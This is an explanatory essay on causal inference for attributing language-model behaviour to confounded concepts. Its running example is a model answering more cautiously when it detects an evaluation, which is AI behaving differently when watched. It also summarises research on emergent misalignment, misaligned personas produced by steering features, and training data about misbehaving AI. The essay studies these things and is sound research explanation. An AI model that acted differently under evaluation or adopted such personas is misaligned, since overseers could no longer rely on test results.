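# Attributing a model's behaviour to a concept that rarely varies on its own in the data

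## The question and the causal terms it needs

People who study large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, often explain a model's behaviour by naming a concept. They might say that the model refused because the request was harmful, or that it chose its words carefully because it was taking a test. A concept in this sense is any property of a text or situation that a person can name and label. Attributing a behaviour to a concept means claiming that the concept causes the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it. Such claims are hard to establish because concepts rarely occur alone. Harmful requests cluster around certain topics, for example, and tests share a layout. Two concepts are confounded when they occur together so often that their separate effects are hard or impossible to tell apart.

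This invented example is simplified from real work on whether models notice that they are being tested. A researcher has 1,000 prompts and the model's answer to each. Concept A is "the model is being evaluated". Concept B is "the prompt has a benchmark format", meaning it looks like an item from a standard test set, such as a numbered question with lettered options. The behaviour of interest is a cautious answer, one that hedges, adds warnings or declines.

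| | B: benchmark format | Not B: other format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evaluation | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| Not A: ordinary use | 5 | 495 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The correlation between A (evaluation) and B (layout) is 0.98. Suppose that the model answers cautiously on 80 per cent of the prompts with both properties and on 20 per cent of the prompts with neither. The researcher cannot credit this 60-point gap to A from these two rates alone. The model's caution could depend only on evaluation, only on layout, on each property for 30 points, or on both being present together. These explanations differ only in what they predict for the ten prompts that have just one of the properties. If caution depends only on evaluation, about four of the five prompts with A alone should draw a cautious answer; if it depends only on layout, about one should. Five prompts are enough to roughly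 separate those two cases, but not to separate the first from the case in which the properties contribute equally, since a true rate of 50 per cent yields four or more cautious answers out of five about 19 per cent of the time.

### What it would mean for A to matter

Statisticians usually state causal claims in terms of potential outcomes, a framework introduced by Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and developed by Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Each unit in a study has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it (Ding, 2023, *A First Course in Causal Inference*). Here the unit is a prompt and the treatment is A. Y(1) is 1 if the model would answer cautiously when the prompt is part of an evaluation, and Y(0) is 1 if it would answer cautiously when there is no evaluation and everything else is the same. The causal effect of A on that prompt is Y(1) − Y(0). Because language models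 usually sample their answers at random, it is often better to treat each potential outcome as the probability of a cautious answer.

A study ordinarily shows only one of the two outcomes for any one unit, since a patient, for example, either takes the drug or does not. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, and many others call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore settle for the average causal effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over some population. This average can be zero even when the treatment affects individuals. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, imagine knowing whether each of the 20 members of Zeus's family would die with a heart transplant and without one. Ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero, yet the transplant kills six people and saves six others.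 Similarly, a model could grow more cautious under evaluation on some prompts and less cautious on others, and show no average effect of A.

Unlike a patient, who cannot live the same week twice, a language model can be run again with the same weights on an altered prompt. But the new prompt must change A without changing B. In causal inference, an intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the others as they are. Rewriting a test question as a chat message to remove every sign of a test changes both A and B.

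A study should therefore state its estimand, the exact quantity it aims to estimate. "The effect of A on caution" could mean the average effect over all 1,000 prompts or only over the 500 in benchmark format, and these can differ if evaluation matters more in one format than in the other. It could also mean the effect of switching A and B on together. The data are excellent for estimating this joint effect, with 495 prompts on each side of the comparison, but a researcher who reports it as the effect of A alone is reporting a different estimand from the one named.

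An estimand is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Formally, Ding defines this as being able to write the estimand as a function of the distribution of the observed data. Identifiability rarely comes up in most of classical statistics, because the mean of an observed variable is automatically identifiable. Causal effects involve unobserved outcomes, so researchers have to argue that the effects are identifiable, and the argument normally rests on three conditions.

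### Three conditions for learning an effect from observed data

*Consistency* requires that the outcome a unit shows under the treatment it received is its potential outcome for that treatment. This is not obviously true when the treatment has several versions. Hernán and Robins point out that if Zeus would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after a transplant by another, "the effect of a transplant" on Zeus has no definite meaning until someone specifies the surgeon. Ding raises the same problem with the effect of body mass index on length of life, since a person can lower the index by diet, exercise or surgery. Such vagueness is common. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, cite a review of 146 epidemiological studies, 29 of which aimed to estimate the effect of a hypothetical intervention. Only one of those 29 clearly described how to carry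 it out.

"Being evaluated" is at least as loose a treatment. It covers a public test set, a private exercise in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour, and a sentence in the prompt that announces a test. A well-known experiment on hiring, which Ding re-analyses, is a useful comparison. Bertrand and Mullainathan put Black-sounding or White-sounding names at random on résumés, 2,435 of each, and counted calls back from employers: 6.45 per cent against 9.65 per cent. The effect of the name is beyond serious dispute. Whether it equals the effect of race is another matter, since nobody changed anyone's race. Experiments on concepts in text are mostly of this type, because what the researcher can change is the wording. (The framework also assumes that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome, which is a real worry with vaccines and a small one with prompts in separate conversations.)

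The next condition is *no unmeasured confounding*. Confounding occurs when something that influences the outcome is also associated with the treatment, so that treated and untreated units would have differed anyway. The condition holds if, among units that are alike on the measured variables, treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. Random assignment ensures this by design. Without randomization, the condition is, in Ding's words, "fundamentally untestable", and researchers have to defend it from background knowledge. In the running example, B is measured, but the evaluation prompts may also deal more often with weapons or medicine. Confounding is a particular concern for the five evaluation prompts without a benchmark format, which are by definition unusual. If specialists wrote them to probe dangerous topics, the topic could account for the caution.

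Last comes *overlap*, also called positivity: every value of the concept under study must occur together with every value of the concepts that accompany it. As a formula,

P(A = a | B = b) > 0 for every a, and for every b that occurs.

In the example, P(A | not B) and P(not A | B) are both 5/500, or 0.01, so overlap barely holds. Many statistical methods need a stricter version of overlap, in which these probabilities stay above a fixed margin, and the example would fail with a margin of 0.05. Without the ten mixed prompts, overlap would not hold at all. A missing combination is a pairing of values that never or almost never occurs in the data.

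Researchers cannot be safe simply by measuring more accompanying properties. Ding, following D'Amour and colleagues, notes that the last two conditions are in tension. Each variable added to the comparison makes it more plausible that nothing important has been left out, but it also splits the data more finely and makes the treatment easier to predict, so more combinations are missing. Text has many properties that researchers might want to hold constant.

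### Why adjustment deals with confounding and not with missing overlap

Hernán and Robins give a small worked case of confounding that a researcher can remove. Twenty patients need a heart (each stands for a billion, so that chance plays no part). Twelve are in critical condition and receive a transplant with probability 75 per cent; the other eight receive one with probability 50 per cent. Of the 13 patients with transplants 7 die, or 54 per cent, and of the 7 without, 3 die, or 43 per cent. The operation looks harmful. Within each group, though, it makes no difference: a quarter of the non-critical patients die with or without it, and so do two thirds of the critical ones. To adjust for condition, one takes the death rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of all patients:

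P(Y(a) = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, B = b) × P(B = b), where the sum is over the values of b.

This gives 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5 if everyone gets a transplant and 0.5 if no one does. The effect is zero, and the apparent harm came entirely from giving more hearts to sicker people.

If all twelve critical patients had instead received a heart, the formula would still require the death rate among critical patients without a transplant, but that rate would be zero deaths divided by zero patients. The risk without transplants would then be 0.1 plus 0.6 times an unknown number, so it could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. Knowing every patient's condition perfectly would not help the researcher, because adjustment works by reweighting groups in the data, and the data would contain no critical patients without a transplant.

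The same formula applied to the 1,000 prompts shows how much hangs on the small cells. Write r(A) for the rate of caution on the five prompts with A alone and r(B) for the rate on the five with B alone. Half the prompts have a benchmark format and half do not, so the adjusted effect of A is

½ × (0.80 − r(B)) + ½ × (r(A) − 0.20) = 0.30 + ½ × (r(A) − r(B)).

The 0.30 comes from the 990 ordinary prompts. Only the other ten determine whether the answer is 0.60, with the whole effect due to evaluation, or 0, with the whole effect due to layout. Changing one answer among those ten moves the estimate by 10 percentage points.

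Software will often return a figure even when a cell is empty, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, work through a table in which all 15 people in one group received the treatment. A logistic regression with no interaction between the two background variables fills the gap by extrapolating from neighbouring groups, on the assumption that the pattern there carries over. A random forest averages many decision trees and assumes much less. Whether it gave an estimate depended on how much it smoothed across groups, which was controlled by the minimum number of cases at the end of each branch. Its result was close to the regression's with a minimum of ten, but with five it could return a probability of zero, and the calculation ended in a division by zero.

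An estimate of this kind is an extrapolation because it concerns cases outside the support, the set of cases that the process behind the data can produce. It therefore rests on assumptions instead of observed cases. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) call this "extrapolating into emptiness" in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*. Their example compares two stroke treatments, clot-dissolving drugs and mechanical removal of the clot, while adjusting for the time since the stroke. Guidelines generally rule out the drugs after 24 hours. Past that point, there are no patients on the drugs to use for comparison, so an estimate that supposedly holds time constant does not describe any actual patients.

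### Combinations that cannot occur and combinations that happened not to

Some combinations are missing because they cannot occur. Bulbulia's example is a hysterectomy in a biological male, and Zivich and colleagues add the effect of pregnancy on heart disease in the whole population of the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant. Others are missing by accident. Churilov and colleagues describe how a stroke registry might include nobody aged between 70 and 73 who had a clot removed, although younger and older patients did and nothing prevented the procedure at those ages. Researchers call these deterministic and random (or stochastic) failures of positivity. Medical rules fall between the two. Doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients with an allergy to it, but mistakes happen, so the probability is tiny but not zero. Zivich and colleagues would use knowledge of the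 subject to decide whether such a contrast is worth studying at all.

The data alone do not show which kind of failure has occurred. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this by reading their own table in two ways. In one population, the problem group cannot have untreated members. In the other, 1 per cent of the group is untreated and the sample missed them by chance, which would happen 86 per cent of the time with 15 people. The researcher's response should depend on which is true. If untreated members are possible, the effect can still be identifiable, and more data will make it easier to estimate. If they are impossible, no amount of data will help, and the researcher has to study a narrower population, choose another estimand or rely on a model. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe such remedies as trading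 closeness to the original question for identifiability.

Both rare combinations in the running example can occur. A tester can put an evaluation into a casual message, and a student can paste an exam question into a chat window. (Some combinations are impossible, such as a multiple-choice question without choices.) If the two mixed cells each hold 1 per cent of their column, then 100,000 prompts from the same source would include 500 in each cell. But if the researcher had taken all the evaluation prompts from files of published benchmarks, which never contain evaluations in another format, that cell would stay empty even after drawing a million more prompts from the same files. The combination would then be outside the support of the data, even though it can occur in the world.

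### Tools that look inside a model, and reward models

Much of the evidence for attributions comes from a neural network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. A model produces thousands of them for every piece of text, layer by layer, and researchers search them for traces of concepts.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a concept from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information correlated with the label. On the 1,000 prompts, a probe for evaluation that detected only the benchmark format would still label 990 correctly.

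A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common method for computing one takes the average activations on prompts with the concept and subtracts the average on prompts without it. Suppose evaluation shifts the activations by a vector *a*, benchmark format shifts them by a vector *b*, and the two shifts add. The method then gives *a* + 0.98*b*, so the vector the researcher labels "evaluation" also contains nearly the full effect of format.

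A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It is trained without labels, and people inspect and name the features afterwards. The training does not require separate features for two concepts that nearly always occur together.

A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers then use the scores to train another model. The preference data are typically pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. If the preferred answers are both more careful and longer, the pairs may not show which property raises the score, and the model trained on those scores can learn either habit.

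## Three causal questions behind one claim about a concept

"The model does this because of A" can mean three things, depending on where A is. Someone who attributes a cautious answer to evaluation could mean that evaluations in the training data taught the model to be cautious, that signs of an evaluation in this prompt make the finished model cautious, or that the model's internal representation of being evaluated produces the caution. These claims have different estimands, and a study can settle one and leave the others open.

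| Where A is | Estimand | Intervention | Data that need overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Difference in how often models show the behaviour after training with A and without it, averaged over random seeds | Change A in the training data, leave the rest alone and train again | Training data |
| Prompt | Difference in how often one finished model shows the behaviour with A in the prompt and without it, averaged over a stated set of prompts | Change A in the prompt, leave the rest alone and run the model again | Evaluation data |
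| Activations | Difference in how often one finished model shows the behaviour with its representation of A altered and unaltered | Add, remove or replace the representation while the model runs | Data used to find the representation, such as a probe's training data |

(A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.)

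Researchers have tried all three interventions on misalignment, a loose term for behaviour that goes against what developers and users want, such as deceit or power-seeking.

### Changing the training data

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and tested each on thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most of the text about AI lowered the rate to 31 per cent. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, about 1 per cent of the training text, raised it to 51 per cent, while adding the same quantity about well-behaved AI instead lowered it to 9 per cent.

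The filtered model is weak evidence about how text portrays AI, because the filter removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not. The two synthetic collections make a better comparison because they cover the same scenarios in similar numbers of documents and differ mainly in what the AI chooses to do.

Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a specialised chip, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat the runs with other seeds. Their error bars reflect only changes in question wording. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is probably too large to be luck, and the rate fell similarly, from 40 to 6 per cent, on questions for which they had written no synthetic documents. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is much less secure. On the questions without synthetic documents, the model given extra stories of misbehaviour scored 40 per cent, the same as the ordinary model.

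### Changing the prompt

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. When that dataset shows one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, the model sometimes also behaves badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On standard test questions, the resulting models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22 per cent for models trained on 20 per cent insecure code, and to 25 per cent for those trained on 90 per cent.

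The Python instruction changes several things at once, including the layout of the answer and the mention of code. The researchers used more closely matched prompts in another experiment, where they fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and no other dish did. When poisoned fish dishes made up 20 per cent of the recipes, 8.7 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip. The researchers could vary the fishing theme in the test prompts even though fish and poison always appeared together in the training data, but the recipes alone left open how widely the model would apply what it had learned. It applied it quite widely, giving misaligned answers 4.3 per cent of the time to a question about making money in the maritime industry that did not mention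 fish.

### Changing the activations

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers steered GPT-4o with features from a sparse autoencoder. Strengthening any of ten features made the model misaligned, and weakening them reduced misalignment in versions that fine-tuning had made misaligned.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and asked whether training on the text that activates them could produce misalignment. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature associated with harmful "jailbreak" personas produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice. As a control, they steered three other models with randomly chosen features. The best coherent misalignment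 rate for these features averaged 0.2 per cent or less, against 2 to 5 per cent for features chosen by meaning, so the effect did not come from disturbing the activations in general.

Vetter and colleagues next ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the features that had caused misalignment. The top documents contained many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and responses made from the same content did. Activating a feature directly can therefore cause misaligned output even when training on text that activates it does not reliably do so. They suggest that the synthetic data had a different effect because of its question-and-answer structure or its machine-written phrasing. The synthetic pairs had both properties, so the comparison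 cannot separate their effects.

### Four rules that fit the same data

The fish recipes are like the running example without its ten mixed prompts. Suppose only "both" and "neither" prompts occur, and the correct answer in the training data is always cautious for "both" and never for "neither". Four rules fit these data perfectly.

| Rule for a cautious answer | Evaluation, other format | Ordinary use, benchmark format | Average effect of evaluation |
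|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation alone | Cautious | Not cautious | 1 |
| Format alone | Not cautious | Cautious | 0 |
| Both required | Not cautious | Not cautious | ½ |
| Either suffices | Cautious | Cautious | ½ |

The list is complete if the answer depends only on these two concepts and not on chance, since two combinations are missing and each has two possible answers. With three concepts that always occur together, six combinations are missing and 64 rules fit. The last column assumes that half the prompts are in benchmark format. It gives the same value for "both required" and "either suffices", although evaluation matters only in benchmark format under the first rule and only outside it under the second. A study that reports only the average effect would not distinguish these two rules.

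If a finished model follows one of these rules, a researcher needs only two more prompts to tell which, one for each missing combination. The evaluation data can include these prompts even though the training data did not. The result would not show whether another training run on the same data would produce the same rule, or what the model would have learned from benchmark-format questions that were not evaluations. To answer the second question, the researcher has to train a model on data in which evaluation and benchmark format do not always occur together.

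Examining the model's activations runs into the same problem if the researcher uses only "both" and "neither" prompts to find the representation. Under the additive picture from the previous section, subtracting the average "neither" activation from the average "both" activation gives exactly *a* + *b*, the shift for evaluation plus the shift for format. Adding this vector to a "neither" prompt should make the answer cautious under all four rules.

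### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Machine-learning researchers call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, made the term prominent and linked the problem to "a lack of positivity", or missing overlap. They distinguished it from cases in which a misleading cue improves accuracy on the training distribution. Doctors' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions are such a cue. They carry information about the diagnosis that may not be visible in the rest of the image, so the most accurate model must use them. By contrast, an underspecified process can produce an equally accurate model that ignores a misleading cue, but selecting for accuracy does not favour that model.

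In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model from Google, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are, changing only the random seeds. The 100 resulting models were almost equally accurate, with scores that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then gave the models a stress test, a set of inputs designed to reveal reliance on a particular cue. For each of many professions, they measured how much closer a model judged a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to be to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They compared this difference with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, and a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its correlation. They concluded that a stress-test result describes one trained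 model and cannot simply be extended to its architecture or training method.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, built a case even closer to the four rules. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main one. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second gives a grammatical question. Every model was 100 per cent accurate on new examples that fitted both rules. Their behaviour on sentences that separated the rules depended on a side task, in which they copied statements. The models failed to learn the grammatical rule in all 50 seeds when none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, but strongly favoured it when all of them did. With mixtures of the two kinds of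 statement, some runs settled near 100 per cent accuracy on the separating sentences, some settled near 0, and others kept swinging between the rules during training.

Text outside the missing combinations can therefore influence how a model fills them, but it does not always determine the result, and a single training run cannot show how much depends on the seed. This is a reason to interpret the single runs by Tice and colleagues cautiously. They cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, but in the grammar experiment, ordinary accuracy was perfectly stable while behaviour on the separating sentences varied greatly. The same kind of ambiguity appears outside language, for example when a game-playing agent was trained on CoinRun levels where the coin always lay at the far end.

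### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study models' internals should state their estimand and check whether their evidence identifies it. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose rungs are association (do A and B go together?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence on one rung does not by itself justify a claim on the next.

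Their main example is refusal. Let *h* be the activations at some layer and let *y* = 1 when the model refuses. If P(y | h) differs from P(y), then *h* predicts refusal. This justifies saying that a probe can read refusal from the layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that influences both *h* and refusal.

At the intervention rung, the researcher replaces *h* with a chosen value *h*′ and compares P(y | do(h := h′)) with P(y), where "do" marks a value that the researcher has set. A difference shows that this change affects refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal or that the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). At the counterfactual rung, the researcher takes one jailbreak that has already succeeded and asks what change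 to the activations would have made the model refuse.

Joshi and colleagues hold that answering such a question requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, and that editing activations does not supply one. This may be too strict for a network that a researcher can rerun exactly, with the same prompt and the same random choices. They leave open when editing activations gives the counterfactual answer. It is harder to know whether *h*′ changes only the named concept. If the honest examples used to find a feature are also the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" describe it equally well, and a researcher can choose between the labels only by using examples in which the two differ.

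The ladder ranks evidence without showing which of the three causal questions that evidence addresses. For example, Vetter and colleagues' steering results are interventional evidence about activations, but they gave the wrong impression of what training on the associated documents would do.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, and assigned each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 44 to 63) could be read as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because researchers had edited activations and then described "the circuit" for a behaviour, which implies that there is only one. In 23 cases the gap was two rungs, as when researchers trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a concept.

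"About half" is a rough figure. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the main annotation with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims again, and the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34 to 66 per cent depending on the model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's rung. The second score fell short of the 0.6 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Agreement on how confident to be in each rating was only 0.11, so it means little that the main annotator's confidence fell as the gaps grew.

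The overall share also depends on the scoring rules. The annotators scored "may encode" as "encodes", and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the share to 47 per cent. The annotators' instructions placed "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers places it under association. By the checklist's standard, a probing study that uses the word has no gap. Joshi and colleagues present the share as a measure of how readers could interpret the wording, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

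## The view that missing combinations make attribution impossible

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to check that their evidence identifies the quantity they name. If two concepts never vary separately in the data, then by the strict standards of causal inference the evidence does not identify the effect of either one, and no further analysis of the same data will.

People who hold this view start from the meaning of attribution. Crediting a model's caution to evaluation means claiming that the model would be cautious less often if the evaluation were removed but the benchmark format kept. Testing that claim requires benchmark-format prompts from outside evaluations. If a researcher has none, other prompts do not help, however many there are. A classifier that predicts every answer correctly does not help either, nor does a probe that finds evaluation in the activations, because all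 of this evidence comes from prompts where evaluation and benchmark format are either both present or both absent. Any estimate of the effect of evaluation alone then rests on an assumption. The political scientists King and Zeng (2006) make the general point in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that "some questions cannot be answered from some data sets."

A more radical version of this view is that there is no missing rate to estimate. Ding remarks in *A First Course in Causal Inference* that if a unit is certain to receive the treatment, it may not be meaningful to speak of its outcome without the treatment. This seems right for combinations that cannot occur, but benchmark-format prompts do occur in ordinary use. The rest of the argument concerns rates of caution that exist but nobody has observed.

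### Four rates, two of them unknown

Suppose we replace the ten mixed prompts in the running example with five more that have both properties and five more that have neither, making 500 of each. Suppose also that the model now answers cautiously on 90 per cent of the prompts with both and 10 per cent of those with neither.

| | Benchmark format | Other format |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.90 | r(A), unknown |
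| Ordinary use | r(B), unknown | 0.10 |

Half the prompts are in each format, so adjusting for format as before gives an average effect of evaluation of

½ × (0.90 − r(B)) + ½ × (r(A) − 0.10) = 0.40 + ½ × (r(A) − r(B)).

Each difference contains an unknown rate. Narrowing the question to the evaluations does not help, because the average effect on them is 0.90 − r(B), and r(B) is unknown.

The same calculation for format gives 0.40 + ½ × (r(B) − r(A)), so the two average effects always add up to 0.80. The data determine this total but not how it divides between evaluation and format. A researcher can conclude that the two together raise caution by 80 points, and that at least one of them raises it by 40 points or more on average, but not which one.

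### What the data still rule out

The unknown rates must still lie between 0 and 1, which limits the effect. The lowest value is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, when r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1. The model is then always cautious on benchmark-format prompts in ordinary use, and evaluation makes it slightly less cautious in both formats. The highest value is 0.90, when r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0. Every value in between fits the data equally well. Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified, because the data rule out some values but leave more than one possible. Before seeing any data, the researcher knew only that the effect lay between −1 and 1, so the 1,000 prompts have halved the range.

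Assumptions about the direction of each effect narrow the possible values further. If evaluation never reduces caution, then r(A) is at least 0.10 and r(B) is at most 0.90. If benchmark format never reduces caution, then r(A) is at most 0.90 and r(B) is at least 0.10.

| Assumption | Average effect of evaluation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 to 0.90 |
| Evaluation never reduces caution | 0 to 0.90 |
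| Format never reduces caution | −0.10 to 0.80 |
| Neither reduces caution | 0 to 0.80 |

Even the narrowest range includes zero, so the researcher still cannot conclude that evaluation has any effect. The assumptions could also be wrong. Developers often train models to answer exam questions directly, and such a model might hedge less when given lettered options. In that case the format would reduce caution, and the upper limit of 0.80 would no longer hold.

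Collecting more prompts from the same source does not narrow these ranges. Sampling error leaves the ends of the widest range uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way with 1,000 prompts, and by about 0.2 with 100,000. At both sample sizes, the widest range is still 100 points wide and the narrowest is 80.

Worst-case ranges have a reputation for being too wide to use. According to Ding, the statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and gave them up for that reason. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) are more optimistic in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*. They show that if the researcher has measured every confounder and the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the width of the range equals the share of the population without overlap. In the table above, this share is 100 per cent, so the range includes zero however large the observed gap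 is. Even rates of 100 and 0 per cent would give a range from 0 to 1.

The average effect can be bounded more tightly when the missing combinations affect a smaller share of the prompts. Suppose that 80 per cent of the prompts are emails, some of them evaluations and some not, and that evaluation raises caution among them by 40 percentage points. Another 10 per cent are benchmark-format prompts, all of them evaluations, and the last 10 per cent are chat messages, none of them evaluations, with caution rates of 0.90 and 0.10 as before. The emails contribute 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 to the average effect. The other two groups together contribute 0.08 + 0.1 × (r(A) − r(B)), which is between −0.02 and 0.18. The effect over all prompts is therefore between 0.30 and 0.50, although two combinations are entirely missing. "Impossible" is therefore too strong when the gap covers a fifth of the prompts, though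 it is accurate when the gap covers all of them.

### When the combinations are almost missing

Now put the ten mixed prompts back. Overlap holds again, barely, and the effect is identifiable. The remaining trouble is precision.

A common way to separate two correlated causes is an additive model, which assumes that evaluation adds the same amount to the rate of caution in every format:

P(cautious) = c + β × A + γ × B.

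A correlation of r between A and B multiplies the variance of the estimate of β by 1/(1 − r²), compared with the uncorrelated case. At r = 0.98 the factor is 1/0.0396, or about 25. The 1,000 prompts therefore give roughly as much information about β as 40 balanced ones, with ten in each cell.

Because the table is symmetric, the additive estimate of β equals the formula given earlier, which uses only the ten mixed prompts to separate the two effects. If answers vary as much in the small cells as in the large ones, the 95 per cent margin of error on the effect of evaluation is roughly 19 points either way, compared with 4 points for 1,000 balanced prompts. If the rate of caution in the small cells is closer to 50 per cent, the margin is about 31 points.

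Dropping the additive assumption does not make the average effect less certain in this table. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) gives the best precision that a broad class of methods can reach without such a model. Apart from a term for how much the effect varies between formats, the variance depends on 1/P(A | B) + 1/P(not A | B), which is about 101 here and 4 in a balanced design, so the factor is again about 25. However, the researcher can no longer quote one figure for both formats. The effect outside benchmark format now depends on the five prompts with evaluation alone, and the effect inside it depends on the five with format alone. If the model is cautious on all five prompts with evaluation alone, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 48 to 100 per cent, so the effect of evaluation outside benchmark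 format could be from 38 to 90 points.

With only five prompts per cell, labelling errors can also determine the result. If the two concepts always occur together but 1 per cent of the labels for evaluation are wrong, the table has 495, 5, 5 and 495 prompts, as in the running example. The five "evaluations in another format" are really ordinary prompts, with a caution rate near 10 per cent, and the five "ordinary prompts in benchmark format" are really evaluations, with a rate near 90 per cent. The estimated effect of evaluation is then 0.40 + ½ × (0.10 − 0.90) = 0, and the whole effect appears to come from format. If the errors are in the labels for format instead, the whole effect appears to come from evaluation.

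More data of the same kind helps when the mixed prompts are genuine, but when they are labelling errors it only makes the wrong answer more precise. If they are genuine, about 25,000 prompts from the same source would include some 125 in each rare cell and give as precise an estimate as 1,000 balanced prompts.

### How far a question lies from the data

With two yes-or-no concepts, a researcher can find the empty cells by looking at a table. Real studies have many variables, often continuous ones, so researchers need another way to tell whether a question lies too far from the data, and King and Zeng proposed one.

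They were concerned about model dependence, which they define as the gap between the predictions of two models that fit the data about equally well. If a linear model estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it also implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. The software computes both figures the same way. The confidence interval is wider for the second, but it assumes a linear relationship, which nobody has checked at 50 extra years.

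They proved a limit on how far two such models can diverge. Let g₁ and g₂ be the models, and suppose they agree at a point X* in the middle of the data. Suppose too that neither is steeper anywhere than some fixed slope, L₁ for one and L₂ for the other. Moving from X* to a new point x can then change each prediction by at most its slope times the distance, so

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|.

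The maximum disagreement permitted between two models grows with distance from the data. Two particular models may still agree far from the data, but a researcher with no evidence there cannot rule out the models that disagree.

King and Zeng count a question as extrapolation if it falls outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. A question inside the hull requires only interpolation. For one variable, the hull runs from the lowest observed value to the highest. For two, it is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points. Statisticians already knew the idea but could rarely apply it to more than a few variables, because computing the hull takes too long. King and Zeng found a way to check whether a point lies inside the hull without computing it.

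They applied the test to research on the effects of democracy, using 5,814 records that each described one country in one year. In every record, they switched the regime between full democracy and autocracy and left variables such as infant mortality and openness to trade unchanged. Only 28 per cent of the altered records fell inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 fell inside because the data contained autocracies that resembled Poland in other respects, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 fell outside. When they changed democracies into autocracies, 53 per cent of the altered records fell inside, compared with only 18 per cent when they changed autocracies into democracies. So data can support a claim about removing a concept much better than a claim about adding it.

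In the running example without mixed prompts, the hull is the line from "neither" to "both", and the two missing combinations lie off it. A single prompt in each mixed cell would extend the hull to the full square, which includes all four combinations. The hull test therefore does not detect thin data, so King and Zeng also measure how much of the data lies near the combination in question. Their measure uses the average difference between two cases across all variables, with each difference taken as a share of that variable's range. With the ten mixed prompts restored, five of the 1,000 prompts match each rare combination, and all the others are at a distance of at least 0.5.

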